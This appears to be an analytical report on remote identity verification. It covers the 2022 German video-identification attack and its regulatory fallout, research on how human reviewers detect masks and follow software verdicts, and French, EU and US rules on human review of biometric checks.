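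Tschirsich needed one to two weeks, cheap consumer electronics and free software. Much of this is needed only once. Two working weeks spread over 47 accounts, the number in the Amsterdam case, is less than two hours per account. The attacker also needs suitable identity documents, which limits how many particular people they can impersonate, but almost any cards of the right type will do for inventing a new identity. Tschirsich thinks a layperson could carry out the attack with instructions. He didn't test this, so his rating of the difficulty assumes an expert. Even on that assumption, he concludes that the procedure falls short of the "normal" level of trust under the BSI's criteria.

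The government offered a different defence in 2019, saying that it knew of no fraud in which someone had manipulated the video stream and that providers had reported no attempted fraud to it. Tschirsich's accounts undermine this argument because they stayed open until he published, even where he had warned the people responsible about the specific attack. If providers didn't notice his attempts, they might not have noticed a criminal's either. A lack of reports is also weak evidence if providers regularly see fraud and don't report it.

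Still, undetected attacks are possible but unconfirmed. In its reports for 2018 and 2019, Germany's financial intelligence unit warned of clusters of fraudulently opened accounts at internet banks that accepted remote identification. Criminals could have opened those accounts with stolen cards, or by tricking people into identifying themselves for somebody else. The accounts are evidence that criminals abused remote identification, but not that they altered the video.

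Bitkom, the digital industry's main trade body, objected most strongly to gematik's response. Its managing director, Bernhard Rohleder, called the ban sweeping and unannounced, and said gematik should have approached the suspected providers and worked out solutions with them. Patients now had to visit an insurer's branch or a post office, because too few people had activated the online function of their identity card or knew their PIN. He wanted gematik to immediately readmit providers that had no security flaws.

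Rohleder was right about the burden on patients, but after seven failures out of seven, gematik had no quick way to tell which providers were safe. A provider's assurance would not have settled the question. In May 2022 an IDnow executive had said that some providers already had countermeasures against the attacks shown in the BSI's study, but Tschirsich reports that he overcame every countermeasure he met. The club asked for regular independent tests under real attack conditions, which would also have given a secure provider a way to be readmitted.

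Authorities had warned about video identification before the sudden ban. In January 2021, the BSI advised against using it for health data, and two months later the federal data protection commissioner declared it unlawful where identification needs a very high level of trust. gematik had nevertheless allowed insurers to use fully automated video checks.

### Health insurers turn to the chip

In December 2022 the Hamburg provider Nect announced that insurers could use its fully automated video check to register customers for their online branches. For the health network itself, Nect offered alternatives based on the identity card's chip (*Volle Flexibilität*, 2022). Demand for remote identification was about to grow. Since January 2024, insurers have had to provide a digital health identity to anyone who asks for one, according to gematik's *Die GesundheitsID* (2024).

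gematik approved Nect's chip-based procedure in August 2025 for ordering the PIN of a health card, and in November for creating the digital identity that opens the patient record. heise online's *Majority of health insurers offer extended video identification* (2026) reports that about 80% of statutory insurers could offer it from 25 March 2026. Classic video identification remains unapproved in health care.

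The phone reads the holder's photo and data from the chip, and software compares that photo with a video of the customer. The issuing state has digitally signed the chip's data, so altering the picture of the printed card no longer helps an attacker. An attacker with a borrowed card would have to imitate its owner's face, for example by injecting a face swap. The BSI considers the combination of chip and video more robust than video alone.

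Nect's chief executive, Benny Jürgens, told heise online's *eHealth* that the check runs only in an app because fake webcams are easier to use in a browser. He said the recording also includes random elements that force attackers to manipulate the video live. These precautions are sensible, but he gave no miss rate, and the BSI had not formally examined the procedure because its test catalogue was unfinished.

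People still look at some of the results. Jürgens says German rules require staff to review 4% of all cases, including successful identifications. If staff choose these at random, they would probably never see a single successful attack. For a gang that got through 47 times, the chance that at least one attempt reached a reviewer would be:

1 − 0.96⁴⁷ ≈ 85%

The reviewer would then have to recognise it, from much the same video that the software had accepted.

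### Banks keep the video call

Banks faced no such ban. BaFin had reviewed video identification months before the demonstration and decided to keep it as a "bridging technology". Its circular calls for a new evaluation when security incidents become known, but the 2017 rules still shaped practice in 2026, according to *Germany*, a briefing by the law firm Bird & Bird.

PayTechLaw's *Video identification* describes a finance ministry draft regulation of April 2024 that would put the procedure on a legal footing for the first time. Until then it had rested on regulators' administrative practice. The draft would also allow partly and fully automated checks. In Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf der GwVideoIdentV* (2024), the banking industry welcomed that change but called BaFin's existing requirements mature and largely in line with current security standards.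 That assessment is hard to reconcile with Tschirsich's results, unless the provider whose agent he deceived was following weaker rules. In June 2026 the parliamentary lobbying register still contained a request from the private banks' association to keep the procedure in BaFin's circular.

BaFin oversees only the financial sector, so other supervisors can decide differently. Bavaria's interior ministry tells the firms it supervises for compliance with money laundering rules that they may not identify customers by video under BaFin's rules until further notice (Bayerisches Staatsministerium des Innern, *Anlage 1*, 2025).

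EU law will probably reduce the use of these calls more than the 2022 demonstration did. New anti-money-laundering rules, which apply from 10 July 2027, make recognised electronic identification the standard for remote customers. Under the draft technical standards, a bank could use video only where electronic identification is unavailable, unreasonable or disproportionate. Bird & Bird expects this to be rare.

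## What a reviewer adds after seeing the software's verdict

Tschirsich's demonstration did not establish how often people miss an attack. Psychologists have measured this for realistic silicone masks, in viewers without software to help them. In other experiments, researchers show people an algorithm's answer and record how their judgement changes.

### Masks, prints and screens judged by eye

Sanders, Ueda and colleagues (2017), in *Hyper-realistic face masks*, showed 120 students in York and Kyoto 20 face photos each, including one of a person in a silicone mask. The students rated every face for age, trustworthiness and attractiveness, so they must have looked at each one fairly closely. None of them mentioned a mask when asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. The team then told them that one photo showed a mask and asked them to pick it out.

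In a live version, a masked man sat on a campus bench while experimenters questioned passers-by who stood 5 or 20 metres away. In *Hyper-realistic Face Masks in a Live Passport-Checking Task*, Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (2020) had 54 visitors to London's Science Museum compare a traveller two metres away, who wore a mask all evening, with his passport photo.

| Test | Question | Masks noticed | Real faces called masks |
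|---|---|---|---|
| Photos, both cities | Anything unusual? | 0% | 0% |
| Photos, York | Which ones show a mask? | 70% | 13% |
| Photos, Kyoto | Which ones show a mask? | just under 50% | 12% |
| Live, 5 or 20 m | Anything unusual? | 3% | 0% |
| Live, 5 or 20 m | Mask or no mask? | 43% | 9% |
| Live, 2 m | Any other reason to refuse entry? | 13% | not tested |
| Live, 2 m | Is he wearing a mask now? | 90% | not tested |

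The rate rose from 13% to 90% even though the museum visitors were looking at the same mask from the same distance, so the question mattered a great deal. Before the final question, they had read that the traveller would be wearing a mask half the time, and some may have guessed. He never took the mask off, so the results don't show how many visitors would have said he was wearing one when he wasn't. An officer who asked himself the question about every traveller would probably catch more masks, but nobody knows how many false alarms he would raise.

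Skill at comparing faces didn't seem to help visitors notice the mask. Those who noticed it early scored 83% on a standard face-matching test, and the others scored 81%. Only 12 people noticed it early, too few to rule out a modest advantage, but an agency shouldn't assume that the staff who are best at matching faces are also the best at spotting masks.

People made errors even on a much easier task. In *More human than human* (2019), Sanders, Ueda and colleagues showed people photos of a masked face beside a real one and asked which was the mask. People chose wrongly 33% of the time after seeing the photos for half a second and 20% of the time with no time limit, compared with 50% for guessing. The best detectors in NIST's 2023 test missed none of the flexible silicone masks used for impersonation, at a 1% false alarm rate. The gap is large, although the two tests used different masks and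 photos.

*Human or Machine*, from ID R&D, a company that sells screening software, describes an experiment comparing people with AI, using 175,454 images of printed photos, screens, printed cutouts, and flat and three-dimensional masks. It concludes that AI is best at spotting them. That is plausible, given how well the company's detectors did on visible prints and screens in NIST's test. But the large number of images is weaker evidence if many of them show the same few masks or come from the same cameras. A fair comparison would use attacks unlike those in the software's training data, show people the images at full size, and report misses and false alarms separately for people and software. It would also tell people what to look for, since the mask experiments show how much that can change the result.

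### An answer already on the screen

In the main experiments on advice from software, participants matched faces and didn't have to detect a mask, a morph or a deepfake, so the error rates can't be applied to attack screening. But people screening for attacks probably also lean towards the answer the software displays.

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) recruited 376 volunteers and analysed the answers of 343. Each volunteer judged 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. Some volunteers saw every pair labelled with the supposed judgment of a computer or another person that the faces were the same or different. The researchers assigned these labels themselves, marking each pair as the same for some volunteers and different for others, so the labels contained no useful information.

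| Label | Different people judged the same | Same person recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

A "same person" label raised false matches by eight percentage points compared with a "different people" label. The volunteers' ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones did not change significantly, so the label had, in effect, shifted their threshold for calling a pair a match. Labels attributed to a person had almost the same effect as labels attributed to a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement.

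Fysh and Bindemann (2018) found in an earlier experiment, *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, that people followed such labels even when told to ignore them. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found a stronger effect when face coverings hid part of the face. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) found that people also rely on the software more when hurried. A bank reviewer with a blurred selfie and a long queue has both an unclear image and little time. If the detector has wrongly passed an attack and the screen shows "genuine", the reviewer becomes less likely to catch the error.

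Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, used the real output of a matching algorithm that was right about 93% of the time. Seeing its answers improved people's overall accuracy. But people were less accurate when the algorithm was wrong than when it was right, by 19 percentage points in one experiment and 29 in another. Some of that gap must come from the photos, because pairs that confuse an algorithm often confuse people too. Howard's smaller effect is a better estimate of the label's own effect, because that study used the same pairs with both labels.

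On average, people with the algorithm's help still did worse than the algorithm alone. They accepted some of its errors and overruled some of its correct answers. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, also found that people with help did worse than the algorithm, which made no errors on the 160 pairs in their test. Participants knew it had been over 99.9% accurate on similar pairs, but none of them scored 100%, as they would have by copying its answers.

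### When software picks the difficult cases

Software often gives passport staff a list of candidates instead of a verdict. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) reproduced this task with real Australian passport photos in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. The software searched more than a million photos for the eight faces most like an applicant's, and participants had 18 seconds to decide whether any of the eight showed the same person. Half the lists contained an earlier photo of the applicant.

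| Group | People | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Passport staff who review such lists | 24 | 48% |
| Students and other untrained people | 48 | 48% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69% |

The review staff had worked at the passport office for an average of eight years and checked about 60 lists a day, yet they did no better than untrained people. Individual passport officers, including the examiners, ranged from 20% to 85% correct, and length of service didn't predict the score. The examiners chose the wrong face less often, but they were as likely as everyone else to say the right face was absent when it was present.

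White and colleagues suggest that the software made the task harder by finding strangers who looked very much like the applicant. A detector that sends flagged selfies to a reviewer should have a similar effect, because its false alarms are the genuine selfies it scores as most like attacks. A reviewer's error rate on ordinary selfies may therefore underestimate their error rate on flagged ones.

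### Why people miss rare attacks

In Papesh and Goldinger (2014), *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, people compared recent photos of students with identity photos taken up to seven years earlier. Each person judged more than 200 pairs, of which either half or a tenth showed different people. According to Mueller and colleagues, participants missed 25% of the mismatches when these were common and nearly 50% when they were rare. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect. Medical Xpress (2014) reports a miss rate of about 20% when mismatches were common.

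The effect need not come from boredom. Suppose a reviewer's suspicion scores follow two bell curves of equal width. Genuine selfies average 0 and attacks average 1.5, measured in standard deviations. If a share p of selfies are attacks, the threshold that gives the fewest errors in total is:

threshold = 1.5 ÷ 2 + ln((1 − p) ÷ p) ÷ 1.5

When half the selfies are attacks, the threshold is 0.75, and the reviewer wrongly flags 23% of genuine selfies and misses 23% of attacks. When a tenth are attacks, the threshold rises to about 2.2, and the reviewer wrongly flags only 1.3% of genuine selfies but misses 76% of attacks. That makes 88 errors per 1,000 selfies, compared with 227 at a threshold of 0.75. But the reviewer catches far fewer attacks, which is a poor tradeoff for a bank that loses more from a missed attack than from a false alarm.

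*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage images or disease in medical scans. People were much less willing to report targets when they were rare than when they were common, but no worse at telling them from everything else. Small studies tended to report the largest effects, so the average effect may be exaggerated.

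Results from face-matching experiments differ on how often the effect occurs. Kokje and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy when mismatches fell from 50% of pairs to 10% or 5%, though people became more inclined to answer "match". Their 5% condition contained only two mismatched pairs, too few to settle the question. Feedback may explain much of the difference. Caruso and colleagues cite a face-matching experiment in which the effect appeared only when people were told after each answer whether they were right. Because almost every message confirmed that nothing was wrong, they learned that mismatches were rare.

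Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that security professionals also miss rare fake IDs. Even if nobody told them the result of each check, these professionals would learn from the job that fakes are rare.

An agency can insert test cases into the queue. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people searched a short block with many targets and feedback on each answer, then returned to a long block with few targets and no feedback. They remained more willing to report a target. *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022) also found carry-over in judgements of skin lesions, where a block with feedback and few targets made people more reluctant to report a target in the next block.

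Inserting test cases will help reviewers catch more attacks mostly by making them more willing to flag an image, so the agency should expect more false alarms. It also has to vary the test cases, or staff will learn to recognise them. It can use the same cases to measure how often staff miss attacks in ordinary work, as White and colleagues propose for face matching.

Screening by software also raises the share of attacks among the selfies a reviewer sees. If one selfie in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks with a 1% false alarm rate, about one flagged selfie in 12 is an attack. That should make reviewers more alert than if they saw every selfie, provided they don't treat the flag as proof of an attack.

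### Adding a person's score to the detector's

NIST reduced misses by adding detectors' scores together, and a bank can treat the reviewer as one more detector. The reviewer gives each image a suspicion score without seeing the software's result, and a formula combines the two:

combined score = (w₁ × detector's score + w₂ × reviewer's score) ÷ √(w₁² + w₂²)

Suppose the detector's and the reviewer's scores both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and genuine images average 0 on each scale. A threshold of 2.33 then gives a 1% false alarm rate. Attacks average 3 on the detector's scale and 2.56 on the scale of a very good reviewer, who would wrongly flag 10% of genuine images and miss 10% of attacks at a threshold halfway between the two averages. The attack averages measure how well the detector and the reviewer separate attacks from genuine images, so they also serve as the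 weights for the two scores.

Two moderate suspicions are stronger evidence than one, as long as they have different causes. For example, a morph might score 1.8 with the detector and 2.0 with the reviewer. Either one alone would accept it, but the combined score is (3 × 1.8 + 2.56 × 2.0) ÷ 3.94, or about 2.67, which is over the threshold.

The next table extends the example with a skill of about 0.6 for the average professional, based on the error rates for digital pairs in the 2022 morph study.

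| Added to the detector | Weights | Errors | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | | | 75% |
| Average professional | by skill | independent | 77% |
| Average professional | equal | independent | 59% |
| Very good reviewer | by skill | independent | 95% |
| Very good reviewer | by skill | correlation of 0.5 | 82% |

The average professional adds almost nothing after seeing the software's verdict, and giving them an equal vote makes the system much worse. Before setting the weights, an agency therefore has to test each reviewer on the kind of attack it wants to catch, because job title and years of service are poor substitutes for measuring skill.

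A very good reviewer helps a great deal, but much less if the same images mislead both the reviewer and the software. Mueller and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.5 between an algorithm's similarity scores and people's average ratings for photos of the same person. A single reviewer's ratings would probably correlate less with the algorithm's scores, because they contain more random variation than an average. A bank can reduce shared errors by giving reviewers evidence that the detector doesn't use, such as the identity card or other applications from the same phone.

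This formula requires the reviewer to record a score before seeing the detector's. Otherwise the detector's score influences the reviewer's, and the formula counts it twice. Howard and colleagues note that forensic examiners can record their scores without seeing the detector's, with a third party combining the results, and that such arrangements have improved accuracy in face matching.

Evidence from morph detection is thinner. EINSTEIN Consortium's *Man vs Machine* (2026), from an EU-funded border research project, reports that combining examiners' judgements with an algorithm's can be more accurate than using either alone. The examiner adds little when the algorithm's confidence is very high and more when it is low, so the project recommends sending people the uncertain cases. The paper gives no error rates for the combination, so the size of the gain is unknown. In Makrushin, Neubert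 and Dittmann's *Humans Vs. Algorithms* (2019), which analysed 282 people's answers, algorithms made fewer errors than people both at spotting morphs and at matching passport photos to travellers. The study compared the two but did not combine their scores.

Kokje and colleagues found that most of a face-matching algorithm's errors lay close to its threshold, which gives some support for sending only uncertain cases to people. But this approach would fail against an attack so unlike the training data that the detector classifies it as genuine with high confidence, because a reviewer who might recognise the attack would never see it.

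### Scores, explanations and highlighted regions

A reviewer's screen can show a verdict, a score, an explanation, or nothing until the reviewer has answered. In experiments comparing verdicts with scores, Mueller and colleagues showed 54 people the algorithm's similarity score for each pair and 56 people only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount. But those who saw only the verdict leaned further towards "match", and became just as confident about the algorithm's borderline cases as about its clear ones. Those who saw scores changed their minds less when the score was near the threshold.

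Showing the verdict and the score together may lose that advantage. Kokje and colleagues showed both to 75 people, and accuracy rose by only about one percentage point compared with the verdict alone. The score made people more certain of their answers but didn't help them reject wrong advice. Accuracy also didn't differ significantly whether people were told the algorithm was 95% accurate, told it was 70% accurate, or given no figure.

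Asking reviewers for an answer before showing them the software's advice may not improve their final decision much. Kokje and colleagues report early evidence that it changes how people rely on advice without significantly changing overall accuracy. Mueller's participants always answered first, and they still overruled an algorithm that was never wrong. The first answer may be more useful to a bank as an independent score for the formula than as a way to improve the final decision.

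The buttons reviewers are given can also affect how many morphs they accept. Makrushin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Robertson in which people accepted 68% of morphs when they could only accept or reject a match, and 21% when a third button let them label the photo a morph. Robertson has elsewhere reported a much smaller gain from explaining morphs to people, so an agency should test the third button with its own staff and count the genuine photos they reject.

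Software can also highlight the part of a face that raised its score. The EINSTEIN project recommends guiding examiners' attention to relevant features, which could save time if the highlight leads to something they can check, such as a double outline around the iris. For masks, the eyes are a promising region to highlight. Robertson and colleagues cite an analysis which found that the eye region differed most reliably between masks and real faces, and that more accurate viewers relied on it. But a highlight could also work like Howard's labels and make an ordinary shadow look suspicious. To find out, a tester would have to include highlighted genuine images and attacks where the software highlighted the wrong place, then compare the reviewers' misses and false alarms with those of reviewers who saw no highlights.

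## Rules that require a human reviewer and rules that do not

Under France's certification scheme for remote identity checks, a trained operator must approve every acceptance. The main European standard and the US federal guidelines let software accept some applicants without human review. Two EU laws also involve people, but to protect the public from the software's mistakes. Whether a person must look at a selfie depends on the country, the identity document, and whether the software has accepted or rejected the applicant.

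### France: software may reject, but only a person may accept

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, certifies remote identity verification providers, known by the French initials PVID. ANSSI's *Publication of the requirement rule set for remote identity verification service providers* presents the certification scheme as a response to deepfakes, injected data, masks and mass attempts at identity theft. ANSSI worked with the French Treasury because banks use these checks to comply with anti-money-laundering rules. The scheme also covers remote checks for qualified electronic signatures and certified digital identities.

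ANSSI's *Remote identity verification service providers* (2021) requires both software and a human operator to check the applicant's identity document, the liveness of their face, and whether the face matches the document. The applicant records a video of their face and provides either a video of the document or the data from its chip. The operator can declare the check successful only after validating the software's results and examining the evidence personally. A service can collect the videos without a live call and have an operator review them later, as long as it reports the result within 96 hours. Version 1.1 of the rules still applies, according to LSTI's *What is a Remote Identity Verification Provider (PVID)?*, a guide from a company that audits providers.

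Software can never accept an applicant without a human reviewer, but it can reject one without review if it reads the chip and the cryptographic check fails. A check that runs on the applicant's phone cannot count towards acceptance, presumably because an attacker may control the phone.

ANSSI requires the service to alert a biometrics fraud officer, a specialist on its staff, when an operator passes someone whom the liveness software failed. When an operator fails someone whom the software passed, the service only has to record the event for analysis. This difference is reasonable for catching fraud, since only the first decision lets in a suspected attacker. But it may also encourage operators to reject genuine applicants in doubtful cases, because a rejection attracts less attention than passing someone the software failed.

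The scheme also assigns responsibility. For every applicant, the provider stores an encrypted file listing each automatic and manual check, its result, the software version, and the operator who gave the verdict. If an impostor gets through, investigators can see whether the software missed the attack or the operator overruled the software. The bank receives the verdict and the applicant's details, but no score or video.

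Each provider has to test its service at least once a year against the attacks in its own risk assessment, including masks, make-up, injected video and lookalikes. It measures false acceptances and false rejections separately for documents, liveness and face comparison. ANSSI asks for the rates the service actually achieves, so a proper test would include the operators as well as the software. The provider declares which rates it accepts and must tell ANSSI if the service falls short, but it keeps the test results confidential. LSTI mentions standardised thresholds for false acceptances but does not give them.

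According to LSTI, an outside laboratory attacks the service with masks, screens and injected video, while the state tests how well the service detects false documents. Certification lasts two years. At the "substantial" level, the service must withstand an attacker with moderate skill and resources. At the "high" level, it must withstand a stronger attacker, and the applicant's document must have a chip that the service can verify.

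### Europe: full automation depends on the document

The European standards body ETSI accepts checks by software without a human reviewer in some cases. Its standard *Electronic Signatures and Trust Infrastructures (ESI)* (2025), usually called TS 119 461, covers identity checks for trust services, such as companies that issue certificates for electronic signatures. According to Innovatrics' *ETSI TS 119 461*, version 2.1.1 is current and a successor was still a draft in July 2026. The standard has two levels of confidence, Baseline and the stricter Extended. The table shows which level each kind of remote check can reach.

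| Contact with staff during capture | Who checks the evidence | Identity document | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live session | Person only | Physical | Baseline |
| Live session | Person and software | Physical or digital | Extended |
| None | Person only | Physical | Baseline |
| None | Person and software | Physical or digital | Extended |
| None | Software only | Digital | Extended |

A "digital" document carries the issuer's electronic signature, as the data on a passport chip does. ETSI and ANSSI agree that a person alone isn't enough for the higher level of a remote check, but they disagree about whether software alone is enough. The chip stops attacks on the printed card, such as the 2022 German attack, but not a face swap.

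When a person and software both compare the faces, ETSI lets the provider combine them in two ways. They can work in parallel, with any disagreement ending the check. This reduces false acceptances because an impostor has to fool both, but it also makes it harder for a genuine applicant to pass. Alternatively, the person can step in only when the software finds no reliable match. This reduces false rejections by helping genuine applicants with old photos, but it gives an impostor a second chance. ETSI allows both arrangements at the Extended level.

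ETSI requires defences against presentation attacks, injection and deepfakes, whether or not a person is involved. By the end of 2026, an accredited laboratory must have evaluated the provider's presentation attack detection. A laboratory must also have tested the provider's injection defences under the CEN specification, at level 2 for Baseline or level 3 for Extended. Both tests must be repeated at least every two years. ETSI recommends detecting morphed document photos but does not require it.

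The standard sets no maximum miss rate, because ETSI expects the technology to improve quickly. Each provider sets its own goals for misses and false alarms, which must at least match industry best practice. It must meet the goal for misses but only "should" meet the goal for false alarms. A provider that struggled to detect masks could therefore tighten its threshold, turn away more genuine customers, and still comply.

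ETSI requires staff who compare faces to have yearly training, enough time, suitable working conditions, and a fixed list of facial features to examine. These precautions are sensible, given the evidence that people rely more on software when hurried. The software has to meet a measured target, but ETSI's requirements for manual face comparison include no error rate, even though trained professionals in the 2022 morph study ranged from nearly perfect to far worse than guessing.

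*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) makes ETSI's requirements for the Extended level the EU reference for checking people before issuing qualified certificates or attestations, starting on 19 August 2027. The Commission added a condition for fully automated checks. If a provider has targets for false acceptances and false rejections in checks that also use a person, its targets for fully automated checks must be no higher.

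The condition compares targets rather than results, so it doesn't require evidence that software performs as well as people. A provider that offers only automated checks has no human checks to compare them with. In ETSI's standard, the two rates measure face comparison, so the condition doesn't cover missed masks or injected video.

Namirial, which sells identity checks, expects ETSI's standard to replace national schemes such as PVID and BaFin's video rules. If that happened in France, software could accept applicants whose identity document has a readable chip, and no operator would have to review them.

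### United States: a person at the highest level

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) contains the current US rules, which NIST published in July 2025 as SP 800-63A-4 to replace a 2020 version. The rules apply to federal agencies' online services, and many companies follow them voluntarily. They define three identity assurance levels. At the first two, a remote check can run without any contact with staff. At the third, a trained member of staff must deal directly with the applicant in an on-site session.

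NIST's previous version relied heavily on an operator to detect spoofing in supervised remote sessions. The operator could watch the applicant for the whole session and inspect the face for signs of an attack, but this offers little protection against injected video. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the new version adds requirements for detecting injection attacks. According to iProov (2025), organisations that check applicants remotely at the second level without a live session must use PAD and analyse the media for signs of AI generation. iProov sells such detectors, so it benefits from a strict reading of the rules.

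Buyers cannot rely on NIST's requirements until someone translates them into tests. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, published its criteria for the new identity-checking volume in March 2026. Biometric Update says these criteria turn the requirements into things an assessor can check.

NIST also provides for "trusted referees", trained people who help applicants who can't complete the standard process. A referee can make a risk-based decision about, for example, someone without the usual documents. Referees are meant to keep genuine applicants from being shut out, unlike the on-site session at the third level, which is mainly for catching fraud.

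### The AI Act's two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act sets the strictest human review requirement in any of these texts, but it barely applies to spoof screening. It covers remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people without their active involvement by comparing their faces with a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

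According to the law's preamble, an incorrect match can have serious consequences for the person identified. For example, if a casino is legally allowed to compare every visitor with a list of banned gamblers, two people have to confirm any match the software finds before staff turn the visitor away. The rule protects an innocent visitor who resembles someone on the list, but it doesn't help catch a banned gambler who evades the match.

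Howard's face-matching experiment gives a rough idea of what a second person adds. Volunteers who saw a "same person" label confirmed 25% of wrong matches and 72% of correct ones. If two such reviewers made independent errors, the chance that both would confirm is:

wrong match: 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 6%

correct match: 0.72 × 0.72 ≈ 52%

The second reviewer removes three-quarters of the wrongful confirmations, but also about a quarter of the correct ones. The law requires trained reviewers, who may do better than these volunteers, but the second reviewer would catch fewer wrongful confirmations if both reviewers made the same mistakes.

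When a customer opens a bank account, the bank normally compares her face only with the photo on her own identity card. The AI Act calls this biometric verification, and Annex III excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Unlocking a phone and comparing a traveller with their own passport at a border gate are excluded for the same reason. The rule applies even less to a liveness detector, which doesn't identify anybody.

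A less clear case is a bank that also searches its records for the applicant's face, to see whether she has applied under another name. The search compares her face with many others, but she took the selfie herself, so it probably doesn't count as identification without her active involvement. A court could disagree if the bank never told her about the search.

The two-person rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 on a new date of 2 December 2027.

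### When a rejected applicant can ask for a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. An organisation can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has given explicit consent, or if a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, give their view, and contest the decision. In the third, the law must provide suitable safeguards.

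Suppose a bank's detector flags Maria's genuine selfie. If the app just asks for another photo, the effect is probably too small for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. The same may be true if the bank sends her to a branch, though this is less clear if the nearest one is hours away. If the software closes her application and she can't get an account, she has a much stronger case that Article 22 applies. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect.

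A bank can't avoid the EU's rule on automated decisions by having an employee approve each result without reviewing it. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement has to be meaningful, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company that calculates credit scores can itself be making an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. A vendor of liveness checks could be in a similar position if a bank always follows its verdicts.

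Face comparison must meet further requirements because the GDPR gives special protection to biometric data that identifies a person. Software can use such data to make a decision on its own only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both cases require suitable safeguards. Consent has to be freely given, so a bank that relies on it should offer another way to open an account. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make it clearer that companies can rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision, while keeping the right to human intervention.

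Under PVID, an operator normally gives the verdict, so Article 22 should matter less often. It could still matter when a failed chip check leads to automatic rejection. ANSSI separately requires providers to have a complaints process, specify remedies for genuine applicants they refuse, and describe alternatives to the remote check.

Appealing is harder when the applicant doesn't know what went wrong. ANSSI lets a provider say it suspects fraud, but forbids it to reveal which checks it made or what kind of fraud it suspects. An attacker could use those details to improve the next attempt. But Maria can't easily explain that the "mask" was a skin condition if nobody tells her that the software classified her face as a mask. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that people subject to automated decisions can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles applied to their data.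 If the company claims that this would expose trade secrets, an authority or court has to balance the two interests.

A bank can partly solve this problem by giving the reviewer better evidence, such as a new photo taken at a branch. Like any right of appeal, Article 22 protects people who were wrongly rejected but does not help catch fraud.

### The case for the operator and the case against

ANSSI judges remote identity checks against a face-to-face meeting. At the substantial level, a remote check must be as reliable as showing an identity card to someone with general training in comparing faces and spotting altered documents. At the high level, it must be as reliable as the check the state makes when it issues an identity document. This helps explain why the agency wants a person to make the decision. LSTI adds that operators handle complex fraud alerts and validate the final file.

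An operator who reviews a recording lacks much of the security of an in-person meeting, where nobody can inject a video and a clerk can feel the card. The operator has only eyesight and judgement to rely on, but may still notice things that software was not built to look for. ANSSI requires providers to consider applicants who act under threat or who have been tricked into identifying themselves for a service they didn't mean to use. An operator on a live call could ask such applicants what they think they are signing up for, but one who watches the video the next day can't.

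The strongest part of the French approach is that the operator examines every applicant before acceptance, including those the software passed with high confidence. How much this helps depends on whether the operator judges each case independently or mostly confirms the software's result.

Industry's case for automation is mainly about speed and scale. Software can answer in seconds at any hour, and a provider doesn't have to hire more staff as it gains customers. In 2024, the German banking industry welcomed a draft rule allowing more automation. Companies that work across Europe would also prefer one standard to a different set of operator rules in each country. Software can also check a chip's signature or look for a virtual camera, which a person watching a video can't do. That is a reason to add software to the process, but it isn't enough on its own to justify removing the person.

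Neither side appears to have published figures showing that its approach reduced fraud or wrongful rejections. LSTI promises an "absolute guarantee" against identity fraud, which no test could support, and gives no error rates. The German demonstration in 2022 doesn't show which approach works better either.

French providers already hold much of the evidence needed. Their files record the software's result and the operator's decision, and they know which attacks are used in their yearly tests. ANSSI could have each test scored twice, once on the software's results alone and once on the final verdict, then publish the combined figures without naming providers. The difference between the two scores would show how many attacks the operators caught and how many genuine applicants they turned away.

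## Full automation, review of flagged cases and review of every case: a worked comparison

A bank can roughly estimate what human review would achieve from the miss and false alarm rates of its software and its reviewers. Suppose it receives one million applications, of which 1,000 are attacks. Its software misses 1.7% of attacks and flags 0.5% of genuine users, which is about as good as the best passive system in the 2025 DHS test.

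With no reviewers, the bank admits 17 attacks and rejects 4,995 genuine users. The software flags those users along with 983 attacks, so about one flag in six is correct. The table compares this with three ways of using reviewers. "65%" means a reviewer correctly identifies 65% of attacks and 65% of genuine users.

| Arrangement | Reviewer accuracy | Cases reviewed | Attacks admitted | Genuine users rejected |
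|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | | 0 | 17 | 4,995 |
| Reviewers may release flagged cases | 65% | 5,978 | 361 | 1,748 |
| Reviewers may release flagged cases | 95% | 5,978 | 66 | 250 |
| Reviewers decide every case | 65% | 1,000,000 | 350 | 349,650 |
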